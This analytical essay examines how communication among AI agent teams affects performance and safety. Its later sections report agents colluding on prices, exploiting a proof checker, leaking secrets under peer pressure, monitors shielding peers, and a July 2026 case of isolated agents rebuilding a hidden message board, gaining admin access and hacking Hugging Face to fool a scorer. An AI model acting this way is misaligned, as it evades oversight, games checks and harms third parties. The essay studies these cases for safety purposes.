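Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can study news and regulation, another company filings and a third operations, and a manager then combines their findings. Teams with a manager scored 81 per cent higher than a single agent, an improvement of 28 percentage points. Separate agents that exchanged no messages achieved 20 of those points, so most of the gain came from searching in parallel.

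The Minecraft tasks have to be done in sequence. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall in three turns. A team gave the recipe to one agent, an inventory check to another and the crafting to a third, although every agent could already see the inventory. The messages used up computing that the agents needed for the task. Teams that talked still did much better than separate agents, so a ban on messages would have hurt the teams badly. But a single agent did best, and the ban would not have affected an operator who used one.

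Averaged over all six sets of tasks, separate agents succeeded 37.0 per cent of the time, teams of equals 47.7 per cent and single agents 46.6 per cent. Communication seems to add more than ten percentage points to a group's success rate, but that only brings the group about level with a single agent. The ten points are probably an overestimate, because Kim and colleagues used a program that joined the separate agents' answers together without comparing them, whereas a real operator could take a vote or test each answer.

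The study's most robust result is that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time. As models improve, they will pass that mark on more tasks, so a team should help less on any given task. But developers will also attempt harder tasks, where a team may still help.

### What messages add beyond extra attempts

A team of five agents makes at least five attempts at a problem, and five attempts usually beat one even if the agents don't communicate. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) checked how often this explains the apparent benefit of teamwork in nine published studies. In 53 of the 123 cases where a communicating team beat a single attempt by one model, the advantage disappeared when the researchers let the single model try repeatedly and combined its answers.

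In an experiment by Choi and colleagues (2025), five agents answered each question separately before debating it. A majority vote on their original answers was right 74.7 per cent of the time, but the team was right only 71.5 per cent of the time after the debate, so debating made the group less accurate. Comparing the team's result with the average single answer, which was right 67.0 per cent of the time, would wrongly suggest that the debate added 4.5 points.

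When every agent has the same information, messages can only prompt the agents to think longer about it. If the agents hold different information, communication may be necessary. Suppose three agents each hold one random bit and have to say whether the number of 1s is odd. Any two of them together can do no better than guess, but an agent that has all three bits can simply count the 1s.

Other comparisons that gave single agents and teams equal computing also favour single agents or show no clear difference. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), single agents matched or beat teams on questions that take several steps of reasoning. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team scored 1.5 percentage points higher than a single agent with the same number of model calls, a difference well within chance. With two to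 three times the computing, the team only tied with the single agent.

Ordinary software can also replace some of the messages between agents. *CooperBench* (2026) tests coding agents on 652 tasks in which their separate changes have to fit together. A standard tool could successfully merge 13.9 per cent of GPT-5's changes without messages and 20.4 per cent with them. After further programs resolved the remaining conflicts, the share was 27.9 per cent with or without messages. Across the five models tested, the net effect of communication ranged from a loss of 1.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2.

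Communication added more in a test with longer tasks and a fairer comparison. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, ran agents for 12 hours on each of 12 tasks in areas including machine learning, chip software and formal mathematics. All the agents used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model. Ten agents worked either separately or as a team with a forum where they could post and read notes, and in both cases an automatic scorer picked the best result. The teams did better on 8 of the 12 tasks. On one machine-learning task, a team averaged 79.0 points, compared with 69.1 for the best of ten separate agents.

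Communication helped most where agents working alone rarely succeeded. On a task of turning a mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check, the best of 100 separate agents scored 19.0 out of 100, while the best of ten teams of ten scored 54.8. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger model, communication added little on tasks that were easy for the model but still clearly helped on hard ones.

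Wang and colleagues also found that going from 10 to 20 agents raised the average score by about 13 per cent when the agents worked in teams of ten, and by about 6 per cent when they worked separately. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring how communication affects λ, the exponent for how much extra researchers contribute. It is only a rough guide, because a score with a maximum doesn't measure the speed of research.

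### How much communication is enough

Kim and colleagues report that success levels off at about 0.39 messages per turn. If so, a limit would lower success only if it pushed a team below that rate. But the estimate is based on only three team designs, and multiplying each design's messages per turn by its number of turns gives about 11 messages per task in all three, so the total amount of communication hardly varied. The fitted curve also predicts a success rate of about 33 per cent for the design with the fewest messages per turn, but that design succeeded 45 per cent of the time.

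The study is more useful as a measure of how little data agents need. Each trial used about 4,800 tokens of reasoning on average. If the agents had sent one another all of it, they would have sent only about 10 KB, which is too little for any practical cap to delay.

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, strictly limited how much agents could communicate. In one test, one agent held a table of 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries and a second agent knew which entry was needed. With a limit of 64 tokens, or roughly 130 bytes, the table often didn't fit, and the pair answered 74 of 100 questions correctly. When the second agent could first ask for the entry it needed, the pair answered all 100 correctly. The pair did just as well when the first agent instead sent the table in a more compact code.

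Allowing longer messages did not always help. A table of 1,024 entries fitted into 256 tokens in the compact code, but the receiving model, Qwen3.5-27B, answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. It answered all 25 when Chu and Shen let it reason at greater length. The puzzles are artificial, but the results suggest that agents need only a few hundred bytes if they choose what to send, and that with longer messages the difficulty may be in using the information.

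Restricting the form of messages can harm performance more than restricting their length. Suppose one agent knows which of two equally likely connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. If they may report only the probability that the order and the delivery match, each reports 50 per cent and neither learns anything, however many times they exchange reports. In a fuller version of this test, pairs limited to probabilities got 44 of 60 cases right, while a model that received the underlying facts got all 60.

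Other ways of cutting communication have caused similarly small losses in performance. According to *HyLaT* (2026), researchers have developed several methods for compressing messages or removing links between agents, mainly to improve efficiency. In *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained to cooperate in simulated battles kept most of their performance with smaller messages, though they learned more slowly in a harder battle. *TodyComm* (2026) describes teams of six agents, each limited to one or two links. Accuracy held steady or improved, but some of the agents were saboteurs, so removing links also removed bad advice.

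Large networks can do worse than small ones. Wang and colleagues tried bigger teams on four of their tasks, and scores fell on all four when a team grew from 64 agents to 100. Ten separate teams of ten beat a single team of 100 by 8 to 30 per cent. This is probably because agents copy one another's successes, which helps a small team but can lead a large one to settle on one approach too early. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes.

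The evidence on large teams is limited. Each size had only one to five runs, and in the largest teams the forum's index listed only the newest and unread posts. If the result holds, a rule limiting agents to groups of ten would do little harm to research on such tasks and might speed it up.

Making agents communicate only through a manager could reduce performance much more. When Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager, the agents did worse on three tasks than agents with no contact. Workers had to wait for the manager and learned about one another's findings only through it. Kim and colleagues had found managers useful for financial analysis, so the loss seems to depend on the task and on how well the manager does its job.

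Delaying communication between agents can matter as much as limiting its volume. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026), pairs of agents shared a common record of their work on computer tasks. Two agents running GPT-6 Astra finished 1.54 times as fast as one, and two running Claude Opus 5.5 finished 2.02 times as fast. When agents could post results only after finishing their whole part of the job, the speedups fell to 0.98 and 0.93, slightly slower than one agent. When they could send direct messages but had no common record, the speedups were 1.09 and 1.03. A rule that held every message for inspection could therefore remove the speed advantage without reducing how much the agents were allowed to send.

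However, some delay in sharing findings may improve the work. In *BioMedArena* (2026), biomedical research agents did worse when they had fewer periods of private work before sharing, possibly because weak early findings misled the others.

### Passing internal states instead of words

Text may not be the best way for agents to communicate. As a language model reads, it stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every token at every layer. This store is called the KV cache, and the model uses it to choose each next word. If another model receives the cache, it can continue almost as if it had read the text itself. *Agent Primitives* (2026) describes the simplest method, which joins the sender's cache to the receiver's and renumbers the positions to form one continuous sequence.

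A cache is much larger than the text it represents. A typical model with about 8 billion parameters has 36 layers, each of which stores 2,048 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, each token takes up 147 KB in the cache, compared with about two bytes as text. A message of 1,000 tokens would be 147 MB instead of 2 KB. Sending the cache would take about two and a half minutes at 1 MB/s, but three milliseconds at 50 GB/s, the speed of DeepSeek's network links.

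Most methods have to translate one model's internal states for another. Cache-to-Cache (2025) trains an adapter to merge the caches of two models that have read the same text. LatentMAS gives a group of agents a shared working memory made of internal states. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to models that split text into tokens differently and hold different evidence. In its survey of earlier work, the paper notes that caches are highly redundant, so future methods may need to send much less data.

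The best results come from closely related models. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) tested six pairings of Qwen3 models in which the receiver had not seen the original text. A trained link between their caches beat both text and Cache-to-Cache in 33 of 36 combinations of task and pairing. In *Think Before You Speak*, Khare (2026) blended the two models' caches without training a link. In the best cases, accuracy rose by 8.6 percentage points over a single model, and the receiver began its answer 12.2 times sooner than with text.

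The advantage is less clear between models from different companies. *J-Comm* (2026) reports a test in which Qwen3-8B sent internal states to Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Llama answered an average of 75 of 198 difficult science questions correctly, compared with 73 when Qwen sent text. This difference is too small to mean much.

A cap on data rates could greatly slow this channel without affecting text, while a rule requiring readable language would forbid it. On current evidence, agents forced back to text would lose some accuracy and speed but could still work together. They might lose more if developers trained models from the start to exchange internal states. Kim and colleagues suggest that such exchanges could change their results, since much of the overhead of teamwork comes from putting everything into words.

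### AI research projects

AI research is the task that matters most for an intelligence explosion, and sharing seems to help with it. In *AutoScientists* (2026), six agents tried to improve the training of a small language model. Without sharing, they reduced the model's error from 0.998 to 0.983 after 50 experiments, about 70 per cent of the improvement that the communicating system achieved. Several agents found different improvements that didn't work when combined. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the value of sharing, because the communicating system ran for longer.

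*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a cleaner test with only two agents and three runs per condition. Agents that could see each other's results and failures progressed faster and reached a higher average best score. Removing debate from the research system in *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) also lowered the quality of its work on ten topics. But some agents in the debate had the role of criticising weak ideas, so the loss of their criticism may explain part of the drop in quality.

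Agents that share notes can still repeat one another's work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a case in which two agents with access to the same notes both built the same two software features within 13 minutes. The notes recorded finished work, but an agent could easily miss what another was about to try. Because communicating agents already duplicate some work, a ban on communication would add less duplication than if they always divided work perfectly.

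Agents also need a reason to use the channel. *Athanor* (2026) follows four agents that spent several days trying to improve a language model. For almost 16 hours they read one another's files but wrote no notes for their teammates. Then the operator told them that the team's result would count, and they began to exchange ideas and copies of the models they had trained. From hour 21, every model that set a new best score either combined the weights of several agents' models or came from further training of such a combination. Nobody ran the project without sharing, so it is unknown how much sharing contributed to the final result.

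Much larger projects have the same gap. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a system of about ten thousand AI researchers, organised into laboratories that compete for computing. One laboratory reported a way to train a language model to the same quality with about 30 per cent less computing, but others that tested the claim did not all agree. Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their system with unorganised agents given the same computing. They cite an earlier test with 16 agents, in which a network with peer review produced findings that were better and more novel than those of separate agents.

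Wang and colleagues ran the longest of these comparisons between agents with and without a communication channel. It lasted 12 hours and used a model far weaker than the leading ones. Anthropic has run parallel teams of Claude Opus 4.6 agents that share a forum and code while working on AI safety research, and OpenAI's agents organised their own joint projects in July 2026. To measure what communication adds at that scale, researchers would have to run the same agents on the same research for weeks, with and without the channel.

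## Experiments on communication, rule-breaking and reporting among agents

Agents can use messages to break rules together as well as to solve problems. Limiting communication makes a group safer only if the agents behave worse when they can communicate, and if nobody was relying on their messages to catch misbehaviour. Researchers have tested whether communication worsens behaviour mostly in simulated markets, where collusion shows up in prices. The evidence on whether messages help catch misbehaviour comes mainly from a group of 100 agents at Google DeepMind, some of which cheated while others tried to expose the cheating.

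### Sellers that raise prices without messages

Firms collude when they keep prices high together instead of competing for customers. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether language models would do this without communicating. Two GPT-4 agents each set the price of one firm's product for 300 rounds. After each round, an agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and could leave notes for itself. It had no other contact with its rival and did not know its rival was a computer program. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

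The two products differed slightly, so a firm that charged more than its rival lost some customers but not all. For a product that costs 1 to make, the demand formula in the experiment implies a competitive price of about 1.47. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92 and earn about 50% more profit than the two firms would at the competitive price. Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and both sets led to prices above the competitive level. One set repeated that the agent should not undermine profit. With those instructions, the firms' combined profit came close to what a single owner would earn, and some prices were higher than a single owner would charge. The other set stated that undercutting a rival usually sells more, and it led to lower prices than the first.

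The agents kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. When the researchers restarted a run from an earlier point and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set much higher prices. Each agent could see the other's last price and respond to it, so they could coordinate through prices without an explicit agreement.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that language model agents can keep prices high even when the products are identical and the cheaper seller wins every customer. Standard theory predicts that competition there will push the price down to cost. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models divided several markets among themselves, also without direct messages.

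But high prices don't prove that sellers are coordinating, because an agent may simply misjudge the market. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) looked for the threat of punishment that keeps members of a real cartel from cheating. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compared the rival's next moves in the two versions. Of nine language models that set prices without special training, only one punished the cut. Some of the others seemed to follow crude rules of thumb, since their prices moved relative to the competitive level when the researchers merely multiplied all amounts by ten.

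Tran and Yu repeated the test by Fish and colleagues with GPT-5.2, a newer model. On average, it matched a rival's price cut almost exactly, but only two of the eight sessions looked like a cartel. In a separate test with small models they had trained, two pairs of agents earned the same high profits, although only one pair punished cheating.

A ban on messages would not lower prices if the agents have misjudged the market, because there is no agreement to disrupt. It also would not lower prices if the agents are responding to each other's prices. The operator would have to hide those prices, which is hard in a market where customers need to see them.

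### Turning a message channel on and off

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, varied whether sellers could communicate. Five agents sold metal to five others over 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. The sellers could message one another every round in ten sessions, but not in ten others. All the sellers in this comparison ran GPT-4.1, and nothing in their instructions suggested using messages to collude.

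The table gives these results and those from three further conditions in which the sellers could send messages. In some of these, a message from the chief executive threatened to shut down sellers that did not keep healthy profit margins. In others, the sellers were told that an overseer was reading their messages and that they could lose their trading licence for colluding.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
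|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure for profit | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, an overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Asking prices stayed above $90 and moved closer together when the sellers could message each other. Without messages, the sellers stopped asking for more than the competitive price after the first ten rounds. A separate model also scored the sellers' written reasoning as showing more intent to coordinate when they could talk. Agrawal and colleagues note that a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues found the same effect on prices.

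The effect on actual trades is less certain. The average price was $2.81 higher with messages, but the margins of error overlap. The sellers made less money with messages because the buyers, which were also language models, could refuse to pay. Dividing profit by the gain per sale suggests that the sellers sold roughly 43 of a possible 150 lots with messages and 79 without. Collusion still harmed the buyers, who lost many trades that would have benefited both sides.

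Pressure for profit raised the price by $5.74, about twice as much as the message channel did. Soltes, a Harvard accounting professor, told the Harvard Gazette (2026) about a different experiment, run with the company Andon Labs, in which agents colluded on prices although nobody had told them to cut corners or forbidden them to. He called this a deliberate choice to increase profit. In both experiments the operator's goal gave the agents a reason to collude, and removing a channel does not change that goal.

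The overseer in the auction could also restrict communication. If it gave the sellers' messages its highest score for collusion, the sellers could send no more than five characters at a time from then on. Under this system the average price fell to $86.24, slightly below the price without any messages. The result doesn't show whether the warning or the restriction lowered the price. But when the sellers were also under pressure to make a profit, the overseer made almost no difference, and the price stayed above $96.

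### A cheat that spread through a shared library

Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (September 2026) began as a study of collaboration. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers asked 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. Each agent worked on its own isolated computer but could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library. The system added each proof to the library once the automatic checker accepted it. The instructions forbade cheating and warned that it would earn no credit.

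The agents solved 37 problems legitimately in the first hour. Then one of them, stuck on a hard problem, found a flaw in the checker that let it change what a conjecture meant until the proof became trivial. Less than half an hour later, the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems this way. Other agents had gone to the library to study good proofs, found the false ones and worked out the method. Kumari (2026) adds in *Can AI agents police each other?* that private messages spread the method further.

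The Next Web reports that 9 per cent of the agents exploited the flaw from the start and another 5 per cent did so after first refusing. Another 24 per cent opposed the cheating, and the remaining 62 per cent never noticed it. One agent that changed its mind reasoned that the warning "now appears to be a bluff", because others had cheated without penalty. The rules also rewarded speed, because each problem belonged permanently to the first agent to submit an accepted answer, so honest agents watched the supply of problems run out.

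The agents that objected had not been told to police the others. One checked the library, worked out what had happened and wrote to three colleagues. Another confirmed that the flaw was real, declined to use it, posted a public warning and filed a bug report. Others organised a boycott or demanded that the cheaters lose their credit. They sent their complaints to a feedback line they believed reached the organisers, but nobody read it until the run ended.

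### Whether removing the channels would have helped

The DeepMind researchers see the episode as a reason not to cut agents off from one another. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*, they claim that removing legitimate channels "only encourages" agents to set up unmonitored ones. They recommend attractive, structured channels that people can inspect, penalties that increase with each offence, and rules that the agents help to make.

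Testing that claim would require a comparison with agents that had no communication channels, and none of the three press accounts describes one. They describe a single set-up that produced much the same behavior across several independent runs. That design can show that agents use the same channels both to cheat and to expose cheating, but not what they would have done without those channels.

Without the library and the messages, fewer agents would probably have cheated, even if the number of false proofs had been much the same. The library gave every agent a working example, and some cheated only after they had seen others get away with it. The Next Web states that cutting communication would not have prevented the cheating and would have removed the audit. The first agent did not need a channel to find the flaw, and it might have claimed many of the remaining problems on its own. Others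 might also have found the flaw when they got stuck.

The audit depended on the agents being able to see one another's work, but it did not stop the cheating. The problems were gone in less than half an hour, and the complaints were useful only to the researchers who read them later. An operator can block messages among agents without blocking reports to people. In this case, the operator could have provided the same protection with fewer channels between agents by reading the accepted proofs or by giving each agent a private channel to a person who answered.

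The DeepMind researchers support their claim about hidden channels by pointing to OpenAI agents that built their own means of communication in 2026. These cases are good evidence that an operator can't assume isolation will hold, but they don't show that isolation makes agents more likely to build a hidden channel, because there was no matching group with an approved channel. The DeepMind agents had three approved channels and little reason to build another.

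Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, draws a different lesson in his newsletter, Import AI (2026). He writes that channels agents create for themselves can make it easier for them to develop misaligned goals, and that this is among his biggest worries about the recent incidents. His concern supports the DeepMind recommendation if agents stop looking for other channels once they have an approved one, but if they use both, the approved channel adds to the problem. Neither the incidents nor the DeepMind study shows which is more likely.

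### How teammates' behaviour affects an agent

The DeepMind agents that cheated after first refusing had seen both the method and the lack of punishment, so it is hard to say which led them to cheat. An experiment by Check Point, a company that sells security software for AI agents, isolated the influence of other agents' behaviour. *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, by Laurmaa, describes a test in which an agent on a finance team had to write a report that required a file from a folder its instructions forbade it to open. The correct response was to say that it was blocked and ask for help.

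Before each step, the agent read a board with updates from ten fictional teammates. The researchers had written these updates in advance so that they could repeat each run hundreds of times and change only one thing. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent opened the folder. The baseline was 33 per cent for the series in the first four rows and 44 per cent for the series in the last two.

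| What the teammates wrote | Baseline | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| The restriction no longer applies | 33% | 11% |
| Breaking the rule costs less than the delay | 33% | 9% |
| You owe me a favour | 33% | 17% |
| One teammate promised to comply, then opened the file | 33% | 48% |
| Four teammates did so | 44% | 74% |
| Eight teammates did so | 44% | 98% |

Direct arguments for breaking the rule made the agent more likely to keep it. The teammates that changed their minds made it less likely to, even though they gave no reasons and asked for nothing. Laurmaa suggests that an agent takes a change of mind as a sign of new information but can recognise an argument for breaking the rule as pressure. If so, a filter that blocked only messages urging others to break rules would remove messages that did no harm here and miss the changes of mind that did.

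In more than 400 violations that followed a teammate's change of mind, the agent never cited a teammate as the reason, and about 90 per cent of the time it gave no explanation. An investigator who read only the agent's log would miss the teammate's influence, but would find it in a record of every message the agent had received. This is a practical argument for channels that the operator controls.

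Check Point varied what the messages said, but every run that Laurmaa describes had a message board, so the experiment does not measure how often an agent with no teammates would open the folder. If that rate were also 44 per cent, ten agents working separately would break the rule four or five times on average. If they instead worked in turn, and the first four broke the rule and said so on the board, the other six would add more than four violations on average at the measured rate of 74 per cent. They would add fewer than three if they could not see the board. A channel could therefore spread rule-breaking through a group even if no agent proposed it.

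The real effect may be smaller. The researchers tuned the scenario so that the agent would break the rule about half the time, and an undecided agent is probably the easiest to influence. They tested one model, which Laurmaa does not name, in one scenario, and Check Point has a commercial interest in showing that agents need outside controls. However, a follow-up test used messages from agents that had really broken the rule, and these messages were just as influential as the scripted ones.

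Agents can persuade another agent to break security rules by offering help in return. Head Topics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* describes an experiment in which coding agents had to fix a fault while keeping an access code secret. On one forum, 24 other agents offered to help if the agent posted the code and ran an installation program that it had no reason to trust. In 181 trials, agents posted the code 15 per cent of the time and ran the program 24 per cent of the time. On an ordinary help forum, the figures were 2 per cent and zero.

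Both groups in the AE Studio test had a forum, so the difference comes from what the other agents asked for. The difference also varied greatly among the nine models tested, and most of the leaked codes came from agents running DeepSeek or GLM-5.3. Check Point's single model may have been better at resisting direct requests. A ban on all contact would have prevented these leaks, but so would a permission system that stopped the agent from posting the code anywhere while still letting it ask for help.

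Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* reports that agents in a low-status role were easier to persuade and more likely to carry out harmful requests than those in a high-status role. Making every agent communicate through a manager would reduce agents' influence on their peers, but would give a misbehaving manager more power over them.

Limiting the size of a group might not help much. PsyPost's *artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* describes research in which most models conformed less to the majority as the group grew, and large groups eventually split into factions. The most capable models stayed coordinated even in groups of more than a thousand. Dividing such agents into small teams could stop an opinion from spreading between teams, but agents within each team might conform more than before.

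### Whether agents report one another

In the DeepMind study, 24 of the 38 agents that knew about the cheat opposed it, which is encouraging for reporting, but other research suggests that operators shouldn't count on this. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) covers a study led by Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who warns that a model assigned to monitor another may protect it by not reporting its failures. Critics replied that the models may have recognised that they were in a simulation. Yujin Potter, one of Song's co-authors, said the team had never claimed the models really wanted to protect one another.

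An operator who needs the report has little reason to care about the motive, but the artificial setting could make a large difference. One of the DeepMind agents also guessed that it was in a test of whether it would cheat. If agents report more when they suspect a test, 24 per cent overestimates reporting in ordinary use.

A low rate of reporting can still be enough if many agents can see what the others are doing. If each agent in a group of ten had an independent 24 per cent chance of objecting, at least one would object 94 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for a single monitor with the same tendency. Copies of one model are not independent, so the benefit of having many agents is smaller than this, though using different models might restore some of it. A rule that lets agents communicate only with one supervising program removes this benefit, unless a person also checks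 the work.

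## The July 2026 case in which isolated agents found a way to communicate

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a hacking test and meant to keep each one isolated. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The test wasn't designed to study communication, so there is no matching group of agents that couldn't exchange messages. But the agents continued for days and broke into real computers.

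In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They concentrate on what the agents wrote to one another between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI's own technical report, published on the same day as theirs, covers a longer period and includes what the company's staff did.

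### How the channel came back after a wipe

The agents had no direct link to one another, but they could all download software from one internal store, where each agent could see anything the others left. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note there asking for a file it needed for its task. Other agents began to find such notes the next day, and the notes grew into a message board.

OpenAI had several chances to recognise the problem. An internal team saw an agent using a message board around 26 May. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to a hacking test whose agents were using the store as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, heavy activity by agents put the store out of action, and responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, blocked the weaknesses it had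 found and switched to a fresh copy on 6 July, which erased all the messages.

Testing resumed on 7 July. The earliest agents in the records that Wijk and colleagues studied started at about 21:00 UTC that day. OpenAI dates the first message on a new board to 16:01 on 8 July, about 19 hours later. Late that evening, another agent that didn't know about this board started a second one, which became the main channel. Within three hours of its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

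The wipe deleted the messages but did not undo what the model had learned. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Some of that training took place while the earlier board existed. OpenAI reviewed the training records and found that agents had occasionally used improvised channels and that training had reinforced the behaviour. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised contact stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply. The LessWrong post *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* describes this as a feedback loop, in which training while a board was active made models more likely to misbehave.

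OpenAI thinks the agents picked up the habit while training with an official collaboration tool, then carried it over to tasks where the tool was switched off. If so, the case complicates DeepMind's argument that approved channels keep agents from building hidden ones, because practice with an approved channel may have taught these agents to look for another when it was missing.

### Broken tasks and the move to Hugging Face

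The hacking test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software and one specific flaw in it, which the agent must use to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible because the flaw is not serious enough to let anyone in. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join. Fixing the broken tasks might have prevented much of the contact without any change to the network.

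Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data without breaking in. They could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and expected the scorer to examine their transcripts, the records of what they had done, and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, but the agents spent the following days on large joint projects meant to deceive one.

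The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified 97 as looking for information about the scorer and 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. Platformer notes that the earlier assumption was that the agents wanted the answer key. Only 25 agents cited an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 cited helping other agents. Most apparently joined because the attack looked useful for their own aims, although they learned about it from the board.

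Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "peers doing it. We should continue." Among about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none tried. In the DeepMind study, by contrast, about a quarter of the agents opposed the cheating. Some of OpenAI's agents noted that they had no way to reach a person. A reporting line might have helped a little, but few agents considered alerting anyone.

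### What the group did that single agents could not

Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell how difficult these milestones were, and how much of the coordination distracted the agents instead of helping them. By 13 July, the group had not achieved its main goal, a general way to fool the scorer.

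The agents divided the work among themselves. One of them wrote in its reasoning of "too many duplicate efforts" and began handing out assignments. It sent hundreds, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment. An agent could ask the others to hold off, veto a plan or claim ownership of a resource. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra says the agents mostly obeyed these requests. In one case, an agent suggested on the board that it might email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. Another agent vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first dropped it. But the rules did not always work.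 One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came.

Different agents carried out successive steps of the attack. On 9 July, the agent that had started the main board asked whether anyone had login details for Hugging Face. The next day, another agent found and posted working ones that their owners had exposed on the internet. Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal internal data, and hundreds of others joined the attack. That afternoon, a different agent began running its own commands on the servers. Others took on separate parts of the work under several coordinators. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its software.

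Single agents made most of the discoveries in this chain, some without help. OpenAI's timeline shows an agent reaching the public internet about 16 hours before the first message on the new board, so isolating the agents would not have contained all of them. The board spread each discovery to hundreds of agents soon after one of them made it, much as the shared library did in the DeepMind study.

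Agents also handed over unfinished work. Each agent had a limited reasoning budget, and its run ended when the budget ran out. About ten hours after the main board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of findings, and the new agent decided not to repeat an inspection the founder had already made. The new agent became the coordinator that sent hundreds of assignments.

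On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator control. A group of agents can therefore keep what it has learned after all its members have stopped, without any change to a model's weights. Ending a run does not erase that knowledge unless the operator also finds and deletes what the agents left behind.

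### Experiments that put an agent's own task at risk

Some experiments were possible only because the agents could communicate. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it never sees how the scorer treats that answer. Several agents arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after they had finished. A mistake in setting this up could have made them fail, and only other agents could use the result. About a dozen other agents contributed advice or code to one of these attempts, which revealed part of the command that ran the scorer.

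In another experiment, an agent agreed to test whether it could make its computer restart in a useful way, and it did not come back. Over the next ten minutes, others on the board grew more certain that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test. If the agents had been isolated, many could have been lost to the same mistake. Here one loss was enough to warn the group, though a different experiment could still cause another.

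Wijk and colleagues describe some of this as altruism toward other agents, but the volunteers often gave up little. Many had nearly exhausted their budgets or believed that the scorer would reject them whatever they did. One that still had a large budget reasoned that its own prospects were "already near zero" and that giving them up was rational. The agent that first proposed reporting on the scorer withdrew from a riskier version of its own experiment because it estimated a more than 10 per cent chance of spoiling its task and saw little to gain.

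Agents also put pressure on one another. One promised to take part in a risky test, then asked for a two-hour delay. Another told the first agent that it had nothing left to lose and that the result would save hundreds. The first agent then apparently went ahead. Whatever the reasons for such choices, the effect resembled the advantage that Bostrom expected of a "copy clan", even though OpenAI had given each agent its own task and had not told it to help the others.

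### How little data the agents sent

The investigators counted 63,363 separate messages on the main board up to the end of 13 July. They also identified 5,161 files, which the agents had split into 972,978 fragments because the board limited the length of each entry. The published examples suggest that a typical message took up about 150 bytes and a typical fragment about 200. These assumed sizes give the following estimates of the traffic over five days.

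| Traffic on the main board | Total | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
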